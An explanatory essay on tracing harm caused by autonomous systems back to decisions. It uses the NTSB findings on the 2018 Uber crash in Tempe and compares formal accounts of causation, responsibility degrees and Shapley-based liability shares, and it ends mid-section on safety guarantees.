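# Assigning responsibility for errors in autonomous systems, and why safety depends on tracing them to decisions

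## What does it mean to trace an error to a decision?

An autonomous system is a machine or program that chooses actions without a person approving each one. Examples include driverless cars, warehouse robots and many of the software agents that companies build on language models. When such a system causes harm, somebody usually has to trace the harm back to a decision, meaning a point where a person, program or organisation chose one action, or no action, when another was available. Engineers do this to learn what to change. Courts do it to settle who must pay or face punishment, and may stop at a different decision.

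When an ordinary car crashes, the search for the cause tends to end at the driver or a broken part. With an autonomous car, the search has to go further, because the decision that led to the crash may lie in software that engineers wrote long before the trip, or in a manager's staffing plan. In one well-documented case, an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, on the evening of 18 March 2018.

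### The crash in Tempe

The car was a Volvo XC90 running experimental driving software from Uber's self-driving division, the Advanced Technologies Group. An employee, the vehicle operator, sat in the driver's seat to watch the road and take over in an emergency. Herzberg was pushing a bicycle across a wide road, away from any crosswalk. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the last seconds before the collision from the car's data. The table is based on the NTSB's report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

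| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Events |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Radar detects Herzberg about 350 feet ahead. The software classifies her as a vehicle, outside the car's path. |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Lidar, which measures distance with laser light, detects an unknown object ("other"). The software treats it as static. |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | The class changes to vehicle, still static. |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | The software predicts that the "vehicle" will drive along the next lane to the left. |
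| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | The class alternates several times between vehicle and "other". |
| 2.6 | 44.6 | The class changes to bicycle, static. |
| 2.5 | 44.6 | The software predicts that the bicycle will travel along the next lane. |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | The class returns to "other", now partly in the car's lane. The software plans to steer around it. |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | The class returns to bicycle, fully in the car's path. Steering around it is no longer possible, and a one-second delay before braking begins. |
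| 0.2 | 40.5 | The delay ends. An alarm sounds and the software plans a gradual slowdown. |
| 0.02 | 39.0 | The operator takes the steering wheel. |

The car hit Herzberg at 39 mph and she died at the scene. The operator first braked 0.7 seconds after the impact.

The changes of class did so much damage because the software predicted an object's movement from its earlier positions and a goal typical of its class. For example, it normally predicted that a vehicle in a lane would continue along that lane. Whenever the class changed, the software discarded the earlier positions, as the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* explains. Herzberg was crossing the road the whole time. The software could have inferred this from her speed if it had consistently classified her as a pedestrian, but it never did, and its designers had not included crossing outside a crosswalk among the goals it could assign.

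Uber called the one-second delay "action suppression". It applied in emergencies, which the company defined as situations that needed braking harder than 7 metres per second squared (about 0.7 g) or a change in deceleration faster than 5 metres per second cubed. The software withheld braking for that second while it checked the hazard and looked for another path, or while the operator took over. Uber added the delay because false alarms might have made the car brake violently when it didn't need to. The operator got no alert when the delay began. After the delay, the software would brake up to its limit only if that could still prevent the collision. Otherwise it sounded an alarm and slowed the car gently, without braking harder to reduce the impact.

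The operator had a television show streaming on her phone. She looked down about six seconds before the impact and up again about one second before it. While the car was moving on public roads, she had spent 34 percent of the time looking down towards where she had put the phone. She told investigators that she had been using the tablet operators use to communicate with the software, but the tablet's data contained no interaction at that time.

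Uber supplied most of this evidence, and the chief of staff of its self-driving division was in the group that examined the software. The investigators compared the car's recorded movements with data from Volvo's modules, and the two agreed. They could not use Volvo's equipment to check the classifications, because its hazard-detection systems were off and had recorded nothing.

### The decisions behind it

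Investigators traced the error to a set of choices, and there is evidence that another option was available for most of them. They found no mechanical defect in the car that could have contributed to the error, and the software reported no sensor or system failure during the trip.

The software's design is the clearest case. Uber later changed the software to keep an object's earlier positions when its classification changed, and to treat crossing outside a crosswalk as a possible goal. It also removed the delay before braking and allowed hard braking even when that could only reduce the force of a collision. When Uber simulated the crash with software from September 2018, the new version recognised a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original moment of impact and braked in time. Uber ran the test itself, knowing what had gone wrong, so the result shows that a better design was possible but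 is weaker evidence about whether anyone would have thought of it before the crash.

Uber had also disabled the Volvo's factory-installed collision warning and automatic braking system, which could brake for pedestrians, whenever Uber's software was driving. Both companies gave technical reasons: the two sets of radars used the same frequencies, and the brake module had no rule for choosing between competing commands. After the crash, Uber changed its radar frequency and worked out with Volvo which system should have priority. Volvo simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movement with its own braking active. The car missed her in 17 and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three. Those simulations assumed ideal sensors, and the pedestrian function worked only up to 43 mph, roughly the car's speed when it would have begun to brake. However, in a UK track test by Thatcham Research with a motorised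 dummy pushing a bicycle, the Volvo also either avoided the dummy or hit it at a much lower speed.

Until the autumn of 2017, Uber put two people in each test car, one to watch the road and one to note unusual events on a laptop. It then gave both tasks to one person, reasoning that a new tablet had made note-taking easier, and this let it run more cars. Fortune (2019) reported that Cruise, the self-driving affiliate of General Motors, used two people per car. Uber had cameras pointing at its operators but seldom reviewed the video, and usually did so only after someone had reported a possible infraction. Even so, between April 2017 and February 2018 it caught 18 operators breaking its phone rule and dismissed nine of them, so it knew of the risk. The division had no safety department, and its head of operations also served as safety manager, without experience in that work.

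The operator clearly chose to use her phone at the wheel, which Uber banned. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to see Herzberg and begin to respond. But the investigators also described the operator's distraction as a typical effect of automation complacency, in which people stop watching a machine that rarely goes wrong. She had completed the same route in autonomous mode 73 times.

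People outside Uber also made some of the decisions. Herzberg crossed where signs prohibited it, with enough methamphetamine in her blood to strongly indicate impairment. Arizona did not require companies to submit an application if they tested with a person in the car. Tempe had laid a brick pattern on the median that looked like a footpath, and it replaced the bricks with rocks after the crash.

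The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road and the driving system as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of operators and lack of measures against complacency as contributing factors, and traced all three to an inadequate safety culture. The last factors it listed were Herzberg's crossing and the state's insufficient oversight. It did not list the brick pattern. An investigator could have traced the causes further back, and some safety researchers doubt that accidents have a root cause.

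### Fault, error and failure

Engineers distinguish between faults, errors and failures. A fault is a defect or wrong choice, an error is the wrong internal state it produces, and a failure is the wrong behaviour that someone can see from outside. In the Tempe crash, one fault was the rule that discarded an object's earlier positions whenever the system reclassified it. The error, 2.5 seconds before impact, was a model of the road in which a bicycle was travelling along the neighbouring lane and posed no threat. The failure was that the car kept going towards a person at more than 40 mph.

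The same sequence repeats at each boundary inside the system. An engineer who tests only the perception software would already count the wrong prediction as a failure. The planning software then receives that prediction as a faulty input and produces a wrong plan.

The component where a failure appears is therefore a poor guide to where it began. A witness at the roadside might have suspected the brakes, which worked, or the operator, who looked up too late. The decision-level origin of a failure is the decision or decisions that led to it. In Tempe, these included a tracking rule, the disabling of a braking system and a staffing change, all made before the trip. A system has traceability when people can follow a failure back to that origin using evidence rather than a correct guess.

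### What "responsible" can mean

Saying that someone was responsible for Herzberg's death can mean several things. *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes the main senses, following the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart. *What's my role?* (Ryan, Porter and colleagues, 2023) applies them to the Tempe crash.

Causal responsibility is the broadest sense and requires only that something was one of the causes. The tracking rule and Herzberg's choice of where to cross were both causes of her death.

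Responsibility by role covers the tasks and duties that come with a position. The operator's role was to watch the road with her hands hovering above the wheel and her foot above the brake. Porter and colleagues add that a role should be achievable in practice. Hers may not have been, since the NTSB concluded from the research that humans are very poor at monitoring automation for failures.

Moral responsibility requires not only causing the error but also being able to choose otherwise and to foresee what might follow. The operator could have put her phone away, and she had a rule requiring her to. Ryan and colleagues hold Uber morally responsible for its weak safety culture. They hold it only causally responsible for its inadequate risk analysis, because staff worked under heavy pressure and may not have acted freely. That excuse seems to apply better to individual employees than to the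 company.

Legal liability means that a person or company can be punished or pursued for compensation. The operator pleaded guilty to endangerment, while Uber faced no criminal charge and settled with the family out of court.

Accountability means having to explain one's conduct to someone who can impose consequences. (Porter and colleagues use the word more narrowly, to mean deserving blame for falling short of a moral standard.) In Tempe, one body could impose consequences and another received the explanation. Arizona could stop Uber's tests, and did so eight days after the crash, but it had never required Uber to file a statement or application with the state's transport department. The NTSB got a detailed explanation, but it can only make recommendations, and federal law bars the use of its reports in lawsuits for damages.

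These senses depend loosely on one another. Porter and colleagues treat causal responsibility as necessary for moral responsibility and for liability, but never sufficient. There are legal exceptions to this requirement, such as when an employer must pay for an employee's wrong without having contributed to it. On their account, software can be a cause and can have tasks, but it cannot bear blame or liability because it is not a legal person and cannot choose to act otherwise. They therefore mark a machine's "decisions" with an asterisk. Tracing an error may well lead to such a decision, and an inquiry into blame then has to continue to the people and organisations behind it.

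### Causing and authorising

People often confuse the question of which decision caused the harm with the question of who authorised the system to make it. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study of interacting AI agents written for the Australian government, treats answering them as separate tasks that fail in different ways. Investigators may be unable to find the cause because the records are incomplete, or because they can't identify the decisive step in a complete record. There may also be no decisive step, if the harm resulted from many actions that were each reasonable on their own. Finding who authorised the system fails when identities are unclear, for instance because several people share one account or the logs don't record whom an agent was acting for in a given task.

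In Tempe, one decision close to the harm was the software's suppression of braking 1.2 seconds before impact. The operator had switched the software on about 19 minutes earlier. This authorised it to drive, but did not authorise the braking delay, which Uber had built in. Uber had also approved testing at night and at up to 45 mph, and Arizona had permitted such tests by executive order in 2015.

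Investigators who ask only who switched the system on will stop at the operator. If they ask only what the software did wrong, they will repair the tracking rule but not the process that allowed it onto a public road. Tempe also shows that investigators can learn much more about what the software did than about who made the decisions behind it. They timed the car's classifications to a tenth of a second, but Ryan and colleagues point out that the public documents name no individual behind Uber's decisions, so it is not known outside the company who approved the one-second delay.

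### The case for tracing

Most of Uber's repairs after the crash addressed a particular decision that someone had identified. Cases like this suggest a stronger claim, that the safety of autonomous systems depends on tracing errors to decisions. This claim has three parts.

A safety guarantee is a claim that a system will not enter a stated harmful condition as long as stated assumptions hold. Uber relied on an informal guarantee that an attentive operator would catch whatever the software missed. One argument for tracing errors is that when a guarantee fails, people must find out which assumption failed before they can rely on the guarantee again. An objection is that Volvo's braking system would probably have saved Herzberg, or at least slowed the car, without anyone knowing why Uber's software had misjudged her.

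Another part of the argument is that untraced errors make a system inconsistent, meaning that its parts come to contain states, records or assumptions that cannot all be true. Uber trained its operators to expect pedestrians crossing outside crosswalks, and used motorised dummies to rehearse this, but did not design its software to account for them. Such conflicting assumptions can persist as long as nobody traces a wrong prediction back to the design.

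If both parts are right, accountability rules must ensure, before any harm occurs, that errors can be traced to decisions. A rule that only names someone to answer afterwards is too weak. Pennsylvania took a step in this direction in July 2018 with guidance influenced by the Tempe crash. Companies that apply for a testing permit there must confirm that they meet criteria on data recording, among other things, although the NTSB noted that the state did not require companies to apply.

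## When does a decision count as the cause, and how is responsibility shared?

Any rule that harm must be traceable to decisions needs a test of whether a given decision caused a given harm. Lawyers mostly use the but-for test, under which an act caused an injury if the injury would not have happened without the act. Uber and Volvo in effect applied this test when they simulated the Tempe crash with one thing changed. It is less reliable when several machines act at once or when one fails to act, as three invented incidents show.

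Two warehouse robots, A and B, share a lifting platform, and either can command it to come down. A supervisor program must send a halt when a sensor detects a person underneath. In each incident the platform comes down and injures a worker.

In the *double command*, A and B send their commands at the same moment, and the worker reaches in too late for a halt to help. Either command alone would have brought the platform down and injured her, so neither passes the but-for test, and the injury seems to have no cause.

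In the *late command*, A's command arrives first and the platform starts to move. B's arrives a moment later and the platform's controller ignores it. Again, a halt would have come too late. If A had sent nothing, the platform would have carried out B's command and injured the worker anyway. A's command therefore fails the test, even though it moved the platform.

In the *missing halt*, only A sends a command. The sensor detects the worker in time, but the supervisor never sends the halt. The supervisor's omission and A's command both pass the but-for test, but so does too much else. Suppose forty other machines on the network could also have halted the platform. None could see the worker and none had a duty to act, but each of their omissions also passes the test, because any one of them could have prevented the injury by halting the platform.

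### Structural causal models

Computer scientists and philosophers have tried to repair the test by writing down exactly what depends on what. They usually use a structural causal model, an approach that goes back to the computer scientist Judea Pearl. The model has variables for things that might have gone differently and equations for how those variables depend on one another. Endogenous variables are the ones the modeller wants to explain or test as causes. Exogenous variables represent whatever the modeller takes as given, such as the robots' reasons for sending their commands. The actual values of the exogenous variables make up the context.

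For the double command, let A = 1 if robot A sends its command and 0 if it does not, and define B the same way for robot B. Let I = 1 if the worker is injured and 0 otherwise. The equation for the injury is I = A ∨ B, where ∨ means "or". It works in one direction, like an assignment in a computer program, so a change in A can change I, but not the reverse. To find out what would have happened without A's command, the modeller replaces the equation for A with A = 0, keeps the other equations and solves the model again. This replacement is called an intervention and is written A ← 0. The models used here have no loops, so each context gives every variable exactly one value.

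Pearl and Joseph Halpern, another computer scientist, used such models to define an actual cause, meaning an event that made a difference to one particular outcome. They published a first version in 2001 and a stricter one in 2005, after a counterexample. Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, then simplified it. In this modified version, X = x is an actual cause of an outcome E, in a model M and context u, if three conditions hold:

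- **AC1.** Both the suspected cause and the outcome really happened: (M, u) ⊨ X = x and (M, u) ⊨ E.
- **AC2.** There are a set of variables W, with actual values w, and an alternative value x′ such that (M, u) ⊨ [X ← x′, W ← w] ¬E.
- **AC3.** X is minimal: no smaller part of X satisfies AC1 and AC2.

The symbol ⊨ means that the statement on the right is true in the model and context on the left, and ¬E means that E does not happen. AC2 holds if the outcome disappears when an investigator changes the suspected cause. The investigator may freeze other variables at their actual values during this test, but may not set them to anything else. With nothing frozen, AC2 is the but-for test, so any single event that passes that test is also a cause under this definition. AC3 removes irrelevant details. Without it, "A sent a command and flashed a light" would count as a cause. X can also stand for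 several events together, each of which is then "part of a cause".

In the double command, setting A to 0 leaves the worker injured whether or not B stays frozen, so A's command is not a cause by itself, and neither is B's. Only setting both to 0 prevents the injury, so the cause is the pair of commands, and each command is part of it. Under the 2001 and 2005 versions, each command is a cause by itself, because the investigator may also change B to 0 while testing A. Halpern suggests that what people ordinarily call causes are often parts of causes under the modified definition.

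The late command needs extra variables, since a model with only A, B and I would be identical to the one for the double command. Let P = 1 if the platform moves in response to A, and Q = 1 if it moves in response to B. The equations are:

- P = A
- Q = B ∧ ¬P (B moves the platform only if A has not)
- I = P ∨ Q

In the accident, P was 1 and Q was 0. If the investigator holds Q at 0 and sets A to 0, nothing moves the platform and the worker is safe, so A's command is a cause. No similar test shows that B is a cause, because as long as A sends its command, the injury happens whatever B does.

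Halpern (2014) argues in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* that, in cases like this, nobody can show which of two candidates was the cause unless some variable would have differed depending on which one it was. In a shooting, that variable might be the side on which the bullet entered. Here it is the controller's record of which command it executed. If the controller logs only that the platform moved, an investigator may be unable to tell the late command from the double command.

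To model the missing halt, let H = 1 if the supervisor sends a halt, so that I = A ∧ ¬H. Setting H to 1 prevents the injury, so the omission is a cause. But if the model includes the forty other machines, their omissions are causes too. Halpern discusses a similar case in which a doctor forgets to treat a patient whom 99 colleagues could also have treated. One remedy is to leave the colleagues out of the model and treat their inaction as background.

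Another approach is to rank situations by how normal they are, and to consider only changes that lead to a situation at least as normal as the real one. The supervisor's omission still counts as a cause, because it is more normal for the supervisor to do its duty than to neglect it. The omissions of the forty other machines do not count, because it is less normal for a passing forklift, for example, to halt a platform it cannot see than not to.

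Investigators often trace a failure backwards one link at a time, but another of Halpern's examples shows that the first event in a chain may not cause the last, even when each event causes the next. A patient with a non-fatal illness needs one dose of a drug, and two doses would kill him. Monday's doctor gives him the dose. As a result, Tuesday's doctor gives him none, and because of that he is alive on Wednesday. Yet Monday's dose did not cause him to be alive, because without it Tuesday's doctor would have treated him and he would have survived anyway. Investigators should therefore check directly whether the earliest decision caused the final outcome.

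### The legal test of a sufficient set

Some legal scholars instead prefer to replace the but-for test with the NESS test, short for "necessary element of a sufficient set". Under this test, something is a cause if it belongs to a set of actual conditions that was sufficient for the outcome but would not have been sufficient without it. Richard Wright developed the test from an idea that Hart and Tony Honoré proposed.

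In the double command, A's and B's commands were each sufficient for the outcome, given where the worker was. Each is therefore a cause by itself, which is arguably closer to how people ordinarily speak than saying that only the two together are a cause.

The late command is a harder case because B's command also looks sufficient. The worker gets hurt whenever B sends it. Wright considered a similar case, in which Claire poisons Pamela's tea and David shoots Pamela dead before the poison works. Wright answered that the poison is a cause only if Pamela was alive when it took effect. Halpern objects that this condition does not make the set any more sufficient, because Pamela dies either way once she has drunk the tea.

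Beckers (2020), in *The Counterfactual NESS Definition of Causation*, points out that Wright's defence centres on the difference between an outcome that follows from some conditions merely as a matter of logic and one that follows through a sequence of causal laws whose conditions all hold. Wright requires such a sequence, and Beckers argues that structural equations can serve as the laws. B's command moves the platform only if A's command has not already moved it, and A's command already had. A sequence of laws therefore leads to the injury from A's command but not from B's. On this reading, the NESS test gives the same answer as the modified Halpern–Pearl definition.

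In the missing-halt case, the NESS test identifies too many causes, just as the but-for test does. Halpern notes that it is unclear whether the sufficient set can include things that did not happen. If it can include the supervisor's silence, there is no obvious reason to exclude the silence of the forty other machines.

Wright opposes counterfactual accounts such as Pearl's, but his NESS test is fairly close to them. *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures* (Halpern, 2008) formulates a NESS-style definition using causal models and gives conditions under which it agrees with the Halpern–Pearl definition of the time. All the examples that Halpern and Pearl had used met those conditions. Beckers proposes a compromise in which a cause must pass the NESS test and make a difference in a weak counterfactual sense.

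There is still no agreed definition of actual causation. Beckers (2021), in *Causal Sufficiency and Actual Causation*, argues that testing definitions on one puzzle after another cannot produce a consensus. The paper instead combines six accounts of sufficiency with two of necessity to produce twelve new definitions, and recommends one. Halpern concedes that there is no convincing way to prove a definition right, and that the best one can do is show that it is useful. The dispute matters less for investigators than it might seem, because under all three Halpern–Pearl versions and Beckers's version of the NESS test, any single event that passes the but-for test is a cause. These definitions differ mainly in cases with duplicate or backup causes.

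### Degrees of responsibility

In *Responsibility and Blame*, Chockler and Halpern measure how much each cause mattered by giving it a degree of responsibility from 0 to 1, based on how close the event came to being decisive. The degree is 1/(k + 1), where k is the smallest number of other changes needed before the outcome depends on that event alone. An event that is not a cause has degree 0.

The main example is an election with eleven voters. If the result is 6–5, any of the six winning voters could have reversed it by switching, so k = 0 and each has a degree of responsibility of 1. If the result is 11–0, five other people would have to switch before any one vote could decide it, so k = 5 and each voter has a degree of 1/6.

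The measure uses the 2001 definition, so it allows changes to other events when testing whether the outcome depends on a given event. In the double command, the injury depends on A's command only if B's is removed, and vice versa, so each robot has a degree of responsibility of 1/2. If the platform had needed both commands, each robot's degree would have been 1.

In the late-command case, B's degree of responsibility is 0, but A's is disputable. It is 1 if the investigator may hold the platform's response to B fixed at "none". The objection is that a working platform would obey B if A were silent, so this situation could arise only through a malfunction. Chockler and Halpern let the modeller rule out such settings, in which case A's degree falls to 1/2. The objection also weakens the modified definition, which relies on the same odd situation to identify A's command as the cause.

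Engineers can also apply the measure to outcomes they want. If three states of a system each have a degree of responsibility of 1/3 for a safety property, the system can lose any two of them and still satisfy the property. A state with a degree of 1 is a single point of failure.

Halpern calls the formula naive and mentions alternatives, such as 1/2ᵏ or a version that weights the variables. Suppose one voter controls 1,000 votes, another controls one, and both back the winner. If the first can split the votes evenly between the candidates, the second voter's degree of responsibility is 1/2, which seems too high. Some experimental evidence indicates that people assign responsibility roughly as the formula does, although later work suggests that they also consider how many different ways an event could have become decisive.

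The degree of responsibility assumes that everyone knows the facts. Chockler and Halpern also define a degree of blame, which accounts for what the agent believed before acting. It is the average of the agent's degrees of responsibility across all the situations the agent thought possible, weighted by the probability of each situation. Suppose ten marksmen shoot at a prisoner, and none of them knows which one has the only live bullets. As Chockler explains in *Causality and Responsibility for Formal Verification and Beyond* (2016), the marksman with the live bullets has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others have 0, but all ten have a degree of blame of 1/10.

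A court may care more about what someone should have believed than what they did believe. If the designers of Uber's software never considered that people might cross outside a crosswalk, they would bear little blame for the omission based on their actual beliefs. They would bear much more based on what they should have believed, since Uber trained its operators to expect such crossings.

### Shares that add up to one

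Degrees of responsibility are awkward for dividing a bill because they need not add up to one. In the 6–5 election, they add up to six. The Shapley value, from game theory, divides the whole amount. If the parties join a group one at a time, each can be assigned the harm it adds by joining. A party's share is the average of that amount over all possible orders.

In symbols, let v(S) be the harm that a group S would produce by itself, with no harm from an empty group. For n parties, the share of party i is:

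sᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every group S that does not contain i. In any single order, the credits add up to the total harm, so the shares, which are the averages of those credits over all orders, do too.

Two robots can join in only two orders. If either command suffices, the first robot to join adds 1 and the second adds 0. If both commands are needed, the first adds 0 and the second adds 1. In both cases, each robot's average over the two orders is 1/2.

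| Case | Chockler–Halpern degrees (A, B) | Sum | Shapley shares (A, B) | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either command suffices | 1/2, 1/2 | 1 | 1/2, 1/2 | 1 |
| Both commands needed | 1, 1 | 2 | 1/2, 1/2 | 1 |

The Shapley shares are the same in both cases, but the repairs differ. Correcting either robot would have prevented the injury when both commands were needed, but both robots need correcting when either command was enough. In Tempe, the evidence suggests that better software, Volvo's own braking system or an attentive operator would each probably have saved Herzberg. If her death required all three omissions, each has a degree of 1 and a Shapley share of 1/3. An engineer can see from the degrees that any one of the three repairs could have prevented the death. A court could use the equal shares to divide the compensation, but they don't reflect who was more at fault.

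### Three crashes in a simulator

Niu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Who is Responsible?*, used Shapley shares to analyse three real crashes recorded by the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the US road safety regulator. They recreated the crashes in CARLA, a driving simulator, and studied the ten seconds before each one. They divided the road into cells one vehicle long and one lane wide, and let each vehicle move ahead, move diagonally left or right, or stop, where the road allowed.

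One method of dividing responsibility for a crash considers every group of vehicles at every moment. It calculates how likely a crash would have been if that group had acted as safely as possible at that moment while the others did what they actually did, assuming that everyone drove as safely as possible afterward. For each group, the method adds up these probabilities over all the moments. A vehicle's share of responsibility depends on how much the total falls when it joins the group acting safely, and the shares are scaled to sum to one.

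| Crash | Shares | Computing time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| A car hits a stationary pedestrian while another car drives alongside | Car that hit the pedestrian 1, other car 0 | 3.00 |
| A car making a U-turn collides with a motorcycle, with an SUV in the motorcycle's lane | Turning car 0.5, motorcycle 0.5, SUV 0 | 88.49 |
| An SUV leaving a gas station merges into a truck's lane and collides with it | SUV 1, truck 0 | 1.55 |

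The shares depend heavily on which actions the modeller makes available. The motorcyclist was riding along the lane but got the same share as the driver who turned across it, because either could have stopped. The truck got 0 because Niu and colleagues gave it no alternative to cruising in its lane. If they had let it brake, it might have received a share too. They acknowledge that their measure leaves out law and convention, which would probably distinguish making a U-turn from riding straight ahead.

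### Faulty parts in a braking system

A failure inside one vehicle may involve parts from several suppliers. In *Causal Liability in Autonomous Systems*, Aryan, Chockler and Mousavi propose a formula that a manufacturer and its suppliers could write into their contracts before anything goes wrong. Under this formula, a set of parts is a cause of the failure if making them all behave as specified would have prevented it, and correcting only some of them would not.

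One of their examples is an automatic emergency brake. The speedometer, the radar and a braking coefficient should each have the value 10. Because of faults, the speedometer and radar both give 20 and the coefficient is 18. The control unit multiplies these values in pairs, takes the largest product and adds a constant of 10, but a fault of its own makes it add another 10. The braking force is therefore 420, but the brakes can only tolerate forces below 250.

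Correcting any single part leaves the force at 380 or higher. Correcting any two of the three inputs brings it below the limit of 250, so each of those pairs is a cause. To find the speedometer's share, Aryan and colleagues take each pair that contains it and measure how much excess force its correction removes once the other input is correct. With the radar corrected, the force is 380, so correcting the speedometer removes an excess of 130. With the coefficient corrected, it removes an excess of 170. The average is 150. The same calculation gives 150 for the radar and 130 for the coefficient. Scaled to sum to one, the shares are about 0.35 for the speedometer, 0.35 for the radar and 0.30 for the coefficient. The control unit is also faulty, but it gets no share because it belongs to none of the sets that caused the failure.

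The method also extends to parts with tolerances. In that example, the speedometer reads 5 metres per second too high, with a permitted error of 1, and the radar is off by 2 units, with a permitted error of 0.5. The method assigns about four fifths of the liability to the speedometer and the rest to the radar.

The method always assigns a share of zero to a part that meets its specification, so it cannot detect a mistake in the specification itself. If Uber had specified that its tracking software should discard an object's earlier positions after each reclassification, the formula would assign the software no liability for doing so. Aryan and colleagues leave manufacturers' design flaws for future work.

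### Who chooses the model?

All these answers depend on the model, and a small change to it can reverse them. In the double-command case, an investigator could add a variable X that equals 1 if B sends a command and A does not. The equation for the injury becomes I = A ∨ X, and the injury still depends on the two commands as before. But X was 0 because A did send a command, and if the investigator holds X at 0, A's command becomes a cause by itself and B's is no longer part of any cause. The supplier of robot B would prefer this model, and the supplier of robot A would prefer one with A and B swapped.

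Halpern adds the same kind of variable to a forest-fire example and regards the result as a strength, because someone who includes such a variable cares how the outcome came about, and the model should reflect that. Halpern adds that people who disagree about a cause can then argue about something definite, namely which model represents the world better. This reply is convincing when the extra variable describes a real event, such as the controller obeying A rather than B. It is weaker for X, which only redescribes the two commands. *Expressing Accountability Patterns using Structural Causal Models* (Kacianka, Ibrahim and Pretschner, 2020) recommends variables for facts that people can observe and measure. A stricter rule, that each variable must stand for a separate observable event, would exclude X.

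Whether something counts as a cause can also depend on the range of values the model allows. Suppose company A dumps 100 kilograms of pollutant into a river, company B dumps 60, and 80 are enough to kill the fish. Under the older definitions, B is a cause if A could have dumped some intermediate amount, but not if A could dump only 100 kilograms or nothing. Under the modified definition, only A is a cause whatever A's options were, so a modeller can't change the answer by choosing a different range. Halpern notes, however, that the law would typically count B as a contributing cause.

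People may also build different models because they want to learn different things. If a drunk 18-year-old dies in a crash on a sharp bend, a road engineer may focus on the bend and a politician on the drinking age. Halpern sees no conflict, since each can learn something useful. After the Tempe crash, a city engineer would have had good reason to include in their model the brick pattern that looked like a footpath, even though the NTSB did not list it as a cause.

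A ranking of what is normal gives the modeller still more freedom, and Halpern admits that the right ranking can make any causal claim false. But the equations alone are not enough to identify causes. Suppose a bodyguard puts an antidote into coffee that nobody has poisoned, and the drinker survives. The equations have the same form as in the double command, since either the antidote or the absence of poison is enough for survival. Yet most people would not call the antidote a cause, because of what they regard as normal.

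Halpern replies that the ranking need not be arbitrary. Psychologists have found that people's sense of what is normal depends on frequency, moral rules and conventions, and the law sets its own standards. For example, a seat belt weaker than the legal standard can count as a cause of a death, whereas a court would blame the circumstances if a compliant belt broke under extreme force. In the warehouse, the supervisor's duty to send a halt provides such a standard. Where no standard exists yet, the parties will probably argue about the ranking. Another drawback is that once duties determine what is normal, breach of duty becomes part of the test for causation, and a court can no longer decide the two separately.

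### The cost of an exact answer

With n other variables, there are 2ⁿ sets that an investigator might freeze, or about a million for 20 variables and a quadrillion for 50. Halpern proved that testing whether a single event is a cause under the modified definition is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. Testing a combination of events is complete for the class Dᴾ, because the investigator must also show that no smaller combination would suffice. Testing is harder still under the older versions of the definition, and Chockler and Halpern proved that computing the degree of responsibility is hard too. For Shapley shares, the number of groups to consider doubles with each added party.

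These results concern the worst case, and many disputes do not need a full search. Someone who claims that A's command caused the injury can name the variables to freeze, and anyone with the model can check the claim quickly. Showing that something was not a cause is generally harder, because it requires ruling out every choice of variables to freeze.

A program that searches a long log for the decisive step will still need shortcuts. Aryan and colleagues consider only sets up to a fixed size, so the computation grows polynomially with the number of parts. They compared their shares with Shapley shares on random systems of 5 to 14 parts, with 1,000 systems of each size. With sets of up to three parts, the two methods usually agreed, differing by more than 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 2 in at most 7.3 percent of cases. With sets of up to two parts, this rose to 18.3 percent for one system size.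 These were artificial linear systems, so the agreement may not carry over to real vehicles.

A system's structure can also narrow the search. If a crash happens only when the brakes and the lane-changing system both fail, and each has three parts, an investigator can search each system separately for sets of up to three parts, rather than searching both together for sets of up to six.

As a shortcut, Niu and colleagues suggest first discarding every vehicle that could not have reduced the danger by changing only its own action. This is much faster, because the number of checks grows in proportion to the number of vehicles. But it is essentially the but-for test, so in the double command it would discard both robots, although the full Shapley calculation gives each of them half the responsibility.

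### A cause is not yet a culprit

Kacianka and colleagues point out that a driver who faints at the wheel causes the resulting crash but is not responsible for it in the sense that matters for accountability. The formal measures do not capture this difference. Chockler and Halpern deliberately leave out intentions and the alternatives a person had. On their account, President Truman was partly responsible and to blame for the deaths in Hiroshima and Nagasaki, but judging whether the bombing was morally wrong also requires considering what else he could have done.

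People tend to mix the two questions. Kacianka and colleagues describe experiments in which participants read about two gardeners whose employer had told them which fertiliser to use. One used the wrong fertiliser and the plants died. Asked about the cause, participants mostly named the gardener who had broken the rule, rather than the fertiliser. They did so more often if he had acted on purpose than if it was an accident. An investigator who asks witnesses what caused an accident may therefore be told whom they blame.

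Defenders of the formal approach reply that causation is only the first step. Kacianka and Pretschner (2021), in *Designing Accountable Systems*, argue that causality is the one element common to all definitions of accountability, so a causal model can at least show whose conduct needs explaining. Kacianka and colleagues apply this idea to the Tempe crash, treating the car as the agent and its video and log data as the account of what it did. They find it harder to say to whom the car was accountable, since this could be Uber, the operator, a regulator or several of them.

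The supervisor's failure to send a halt is a cause with a degree of responsibility of 1, but the supervisor is a program and cannot bear blame. To trace the omission to a person, an investigator has to add variables for earlier decisions, such as those made by the people who wrote, tested and approved the rule for sending a halt. The equations may be simple, but the investigator can fill in the values only with evidence of what those people decided.

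## Why would a safety guarantee depend on tracing errors?

A formal test can show which decision caused a particular injury, but showing that safety depends on finding that decision takes a further argument. That argument starts from the conditions attached to a safety guarantee, which concern both the outside world and the system's own parts.

If the system causes a harm that its makers ruled out, then a part failed, an assumption about the world was false, or the makers reasoned incorrectly from the parts and assumptions to safety. The harm alone is not enough to identify the cause. Until someone finds it, nobody knows what to change, and anyone who repeats the guarantee is still relying on the part, assumption or reasoning that failed.

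A guarantee has the form (A₁ ∧ … ∧ Aₘ ∧ C₁ ∧ … ∧ Cₙ) → S. Each A is an assumption about the world, each C states that one part did its job, and S states that the system is safe. If S turns out to be false, at least one A or C is false, or S does not follow from them. In a system with 30 parts and 20 assumptions, an investigator therefore has 51 possible errors to check.
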